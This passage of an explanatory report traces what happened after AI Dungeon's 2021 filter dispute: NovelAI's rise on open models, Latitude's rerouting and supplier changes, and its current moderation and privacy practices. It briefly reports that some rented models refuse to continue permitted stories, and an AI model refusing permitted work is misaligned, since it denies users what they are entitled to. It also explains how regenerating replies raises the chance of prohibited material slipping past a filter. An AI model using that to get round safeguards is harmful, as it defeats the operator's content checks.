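Latitude does not appear to have published how many players or subscribers it lost after April 2021. The public figures measure anger at AI Dungeon or interest in a rival, not how many people left.

About three weeks after the filter appeared, Utah Business reported that the game's Google Play rating had dropped to 2.6, from a peak of 4.8. Players were pushing it down on purpose. The rating doesn't show how many players left, because someone could leave a one-star review and keep playing, or cancel a subscription without leaving a review. The article gives no date for the peak, so part of the fall may have come before the filter.

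The same reporter watched the Discord server of NovelAI, a new rival, grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the product had even an early test version. That is 0.4 percent of the 1.5 million monthly users Latitude had claimed in February, but 30 percent of the 20,000 daily players listed on OpenAI's website. The daily figure is probably the fairer comparison, since people who join a server for an unfinished rival are likely to be keen players. But joining was free, and members could keep playing AI Dungeon while they waited.

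The best evidence that people were willing to pay for an alternative is an October 2021 post by CoreWeave, which rented computers to NovelAI and has also supplied Latitude. The post advertises NovelAI's growth from zero to 40,000 users in three months, but these were registered accounts, and only a little over 10,000 were active subscribers. It does not say how many came from AI Dungeon, but it says authors were the largest group of users, so NovelAI may have attracted people who had never played the game.

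NovelAI's cheapest plan now costs $10 a month. If it cost the same in 2021, 10,000 subscribers together paid at least $100,000 a month. Latitude would have lost less than that even if all of them had left AI Dungeon, because the most active players could cost it more in OpenAI charges than they paid. It may have saved money when some of them left.

Later figures do not show whether the game lost players. *‘AI Dungeon’ Creator Nick Walton Uses AI to Generate Infinite Gaming Storylines*, an undated post by Lee for the chip maker NVIDIA, gives an average of 150,000 new players a month, but a game can gain new players while its regulars leave. In AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022), a Latitude executive mentions "thousands of daily players". That could mean a decline from 20,000, or it could be a loose description of a similar number.

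### NovelAI and the open models

NovelAI's developers announced it on 28 April 2021, the day after Latitude's blog post about the filter. According to CoreWeave, the small team had a working prototype within two days of starting to work together. The beta opened to subscribers in mid-June.

NovelAI's team avoided OpenAI's rules by using models from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that had trained the language models GPT-Neo and GPT-J and published their weights. NovelAI fine-tuned versions of both, using novels and short stories for the GPT-J version, and ran them on rented machines. Because it had its own copies of the weights, NovelAI was as independent of the models' maker as Walton had been with GPT-2 in 2019.

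NovelAI's models had the disadvantage of being much smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Its version of GPT-Neo had 2.7 billion and GPT-J had 6 billion. At the time, models that small generally wrote less coherently over long passages, so anyone who moved from the Dragon model was probably giving up some quality. In exchange, NovelAI gave users more control by letting them edit the text at any point and train small add-ons to steer the model towards a particular style or subject.

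Players who moved to NovelAI could also load their old AI Dungeon story files, because AI Dungeon stored stories only as text. According to CoreWeave's post, for many players the characters in their stories "become almost like family", which made leaving a platform hard. One user described restarting an old adventure in NovelAI and meeting what felt like the same character.

NovelAI still depended on other companies. It moved to the cloud company CoreWeave because of rising costs and slow replies, and NovelAI's chief executive, Eren Doğan, said the move cut cloud costs by 75 percent. Cloud companies and payment processors can also set conditions on their customers, but NovelAI could have taken its models to another cloud company, which Latitude could not do with GPT-3.

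### What NovelAI promised

CoreWeave's post advertises NovelAI as offering "the privacy of full encryption". NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the user's browser encrypts stories before sending them to NovelAI's servers, and that staff cannot read them. Users who forget their password permanently lose the stories stored on the servers, which supports the claim, because a company that could decrypt the stories could also restore them. Users can also keep their stories on their own device.

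However, the model cannot continue encrypted text, so whenever a user asks for a new passage, the browser sends the relevant part of the story over a secure connection in a form NovelAI's servers can read. NovelAI says it neither stores nor logs this text. Users have to trust the company on this, because encrypting the stored copy does not protect the copy being processed.

If Latitude had encrypted AI Dungeon stories in this way, the April 2021 flaw would have exposed mostly unreadable data. Encryption would not have prevented the Taskup leak that same year, because the contractor worked from readable excerpts. A promise not to keep the readable text addresses that second risk only if the company honors it. NovelAI had its own breach in October 2022, when its source code leaked.

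NovelAI advertises "an unprecedented level of freedom", which leaves unclear how the company treats sexual content involving minors in written stories. If encryption prevents its staff from reading stored stories, they cannot search them for violations, although a program could still check passages as the model writes them.

### The rerouting of August 2021

In mid-August 2021, the same month it ended manual moderation, Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI in a post quoted by Techdirt. Until then, a player whose text triggered OpenAI's filter could not continue. Latitude wrote that such requests "will be handled by our own AI models" from then on. GPT-3 would continue only the stories that passed the filter.

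This made the mistakes of OpenAI's filter less serious, though no less frequent. In April a false positive could stop a story, bring in a human reader or lead to a ban. Under the new arrangement it meant a slower reply, as Latitude acknowledged, and probably a less well written one, because Latitude had no model of its own that matched GPT-3. In an undated roadmap post looking back on "a rollercoaster of a year", Latitude described the game's new Griffin model as a fine-tuned GPT-J, the same open model that NovelAI used. Latitude also announced the return of Explore, the feature for finding published stories, which it had switched off during the dispute.

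OpenAI's filter covered more than sexual content involving minors, and OpenAI agreed that some of the stories it blocked could be rerouted to another model. This suggests that OpenAI cared mainly about what its own model wrote. Latitude kept its ban on sexual content involving minors, so rerouted requests presumably still had to pass a narrower filter.

The rerouting did less to protect privacy. Players no longer had to worry about Latitude's moderators, but their text probably still went to OpenAI. If OpenAI's filter ran on OpenAI's machines, it had to receive a passage before rejecting it.

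### The change of supplier

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, replaced OpenAI as Latitude's main supplier. Latitude first called the company just after it launched its Jurassic-1 model in August 2021, then tested a prototype and released it to players as an early version. The exact date of the switch is unclear. In AI Dungeon's notice about the Taskup leak, written some time after August 2022, Latitude said that OpenAI was no longer the primary supplier, and AI21 Labs described the switch as complete that December.

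AI21 Labs attributes the change to OpenAI's restrictions on violence, which made it hard to run adventures with swords and fights, and to the high cost of OpenAI's models. AI21 Labs was advertising its own service, so its criticism of a competitor may be biased. But the complaint about violence matches Latitude's own account of the filters OpenAI had offered it in 2021. AI21 Labs does not mention sexual content in the post, and it had little reason to advertise that subject.

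The post is more specific about cost. Latitude began with the largest Jurassic-1 model, which had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Tests showed that the game did not need that many, so Latitude moved to a cheaper, faster version with 17 billion. It spent part of the saving on Hydra, a feature that generates several replies and picks the best one. According to AI21 Labs, this brought the smaller model close to the quality of larger ones.

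Latitude still depended on another company after changing its main supplier. It had to send stories in readable form to somebody else's model, and AI21 Labs could have changed its rules as OpenAI had. Latitude responded by using several suppliers and demanding stronger data protection from them. According to its *AI Models and Change Log*, the models it added in the winter of 2023–24 included Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and MythoMax and Tiefighter, which hobbyists had built from open models. In February 2024 it added GPT-4 Turbo, which made OpenAI a supplier again, but one of several. Latitude could now drop a model whose rules it disliked without shutting down the game.

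### The Walls Approach

Latitude announced its present policy, the Walls Approach, in 2022. The policy limits what the AI may write, like a wall in a game that a player can walk into without being punished. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the model generates several possible replies on each turn and a filter checks them. If one fails, the game can deliver another. If none passes, which is rare, the player sees a message that explains what happened and suggests ways to continue.

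Latitude does not flag, suspend or ban players over unpublished single-player stories. This removes the worst unfairness of April 2021, when players could lose their accounts over sentences the model had written. If the model now produces a prohibited passage on its own, the game can discard it before the player sees it.

Generating several replies also hides many of the filter's mistakes. Suppose the game generates three replies per turn and the filter wrongly rejects 1 percent of harmless ones. If the errors were independent, the filter would wrongly reject all three only once in a million turns. In practice the errors are related, because all three replies continue the same text. A phrase earlier in the story, such as the "8-year-old laptop" of 2021, might make the filter reject all three.

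Generating three replies also makes it more likely that prohibited material gets past the filter. As a hypothetical example, suppose a story is heading towards such material, so that all three replies break the rule, and the filter catches 90 percent of such replies. Again assuming independent errors, at least one of the three would get through 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single reply. A player can also keep asking for new replies without risking an account. Latitude gave up some ability to stop determined players in return for interrupting and punishing fewer innocent ones.

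Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the filter works. Latitude wrote on AI Dungeon's help site in about 2023 that players "rarely have issues with our filters", but gave no error rate.

Separate settings deal with content that players may not want. The old safe mode sometimes failed to keep such content out, and Latitude replaced it with three levels. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* describes Safe as roughly equivalent to a PG film, Moderate to PG-13 and Mature to R. An outside company, Hive, scores each passage automatically, and if a passage exceeds the player's chosen level, the game replaces it or notifies the player. Latitude says that Hive deletes the text immediately and that nobody there looks at it. Safe is the default, and players can change it. These settings are close to the optional filtering that Walton had described in February 2021.

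### Whether people still read private stories

Latitude's help pages are not fully consistent about human review. The page on the Walls Approach says that "humans never review cases" in which the AI hits its boundaries. But *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes a button for players who think the filter has stopped them by mistake. Pressing it lets them continue, and their story "will be anonymously sent for review" to improve the filter.

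The page does not say whether a person or a program reviews the text, or whether the reviewer receives the whole story or only the blocked part. If a person reviews it, the two pages contradict each other. A third Latitude page, on whether the team reads unpublished content, says staff may read a player's text for support, with permission, or when the player submits it through the "Improve the AI" feedback form. Latitude may regard the button as the same kind of permission, although the third page does not mention the button.

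Even so, this is much milder than the review of 2021. The player starts the review, nobody threatens a ban, and nothing suggests that reviewers go on to read the player's other stories. But a player who wants to use the button has to send the story, so the choice is not entirely free. Anonymity also offers little protection to a player who has typed real names into the story.

Latitude's *What's the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* makes a stronger claim, that private stories are encrypted and "even Latitude staff cannot see them". But Latitude says elsewhere that it decrypts stories before sending them to players' devices and passes decrypted parts to the AI, so it seems technically able to read them, whatever its internal rules forbid. NovelAI encrypts stories in the browser and cannot recover them when a user loses the password, so its privacy promise depends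 less on staff obeying a rule.

### The rules at the three companies

For stories about adults, AI Dungeon's Mature setting does not limit sexual or violent content. Players turn it on by confirming that they are at least 18. Published stories have to follow community guidelines and carry an age rating. A program rates each scenario before publication, and the player who wrote it can appeal to a human reviewer. Players request this review themselves, whereas in 2021 Latitude imposed human review on private stories.

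Latitude warns on its help page that some of the models it rents may refuse to continue a story even when AI Dungeon's filter has not blocked it. Latitude calls this a "hallucination" caused by "censored training data", but hallucination usually means a model making things up. A refusal more likely reflects the developer's training, so a supplier's restrictions can still affect players through the model itself. Players can try again or switch to another model, neither of which would have got around a block in April 2021.

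NovelAI's general promise of freedom suggests a similarly permissive approach. OpenAI has been more restrictive, and in March 2026 it dropped its plan to offer erotica to verified adults.

Latitude and OpenAI both prohibit sexual content involving minors, but they word the rule differently. Latitude says that only content "suggesting, promoting, or glorifying sexual exploitation of children" is meant to trigger AI Dungeon's filter. The April 2021 definition also covered stories that depicted such exploitation without encouraging it. The current wording may therefore leave more room for serious stories about abuse, such as CabbieCat's. However, "suggesting" is vague, and Latitude's safety settings page names the filter after a broader category, all sexual content involving minors. If the filter looks for that broader category, it would still block some stories that the written rule allows.

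A November 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibits using the company's services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". OpenAI applied its earlier rule to invented characters in AI Dungeon, which suggests that "anyone" includes them, though the word could mean only real people. The policy also bans child sexual abuse material "whether or not any portion is AI generated".

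Latitude's and OpenAI's rules differ more in their consequences than in their wording. Latitude takes no action against a player whose unpublished story triggers the filter. OpenAI says it alerts the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, when it finds what looks like child sexual abuse material or a child in danger. To do this, OpenAI must examine some of what its users write, using software, people or both. A player using an OpenAI model through AI Dungeon is therefore subject to both companies' rules, and Latitude's promise of no consequences covers only its own actions.

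The 2021 dispute most clearly influenced these rules at Latitude, which says it ended manual moderation because players objected and tightened its requirements for suppliers because of the Taskup leak. The evidence for its influence at OpenAI is Adler's recollection that the game's traffic led to the debate over erotica. NovelAI launched during the protest, and Utah Business described it as promising to do right what AI Dungeon had done wrong.
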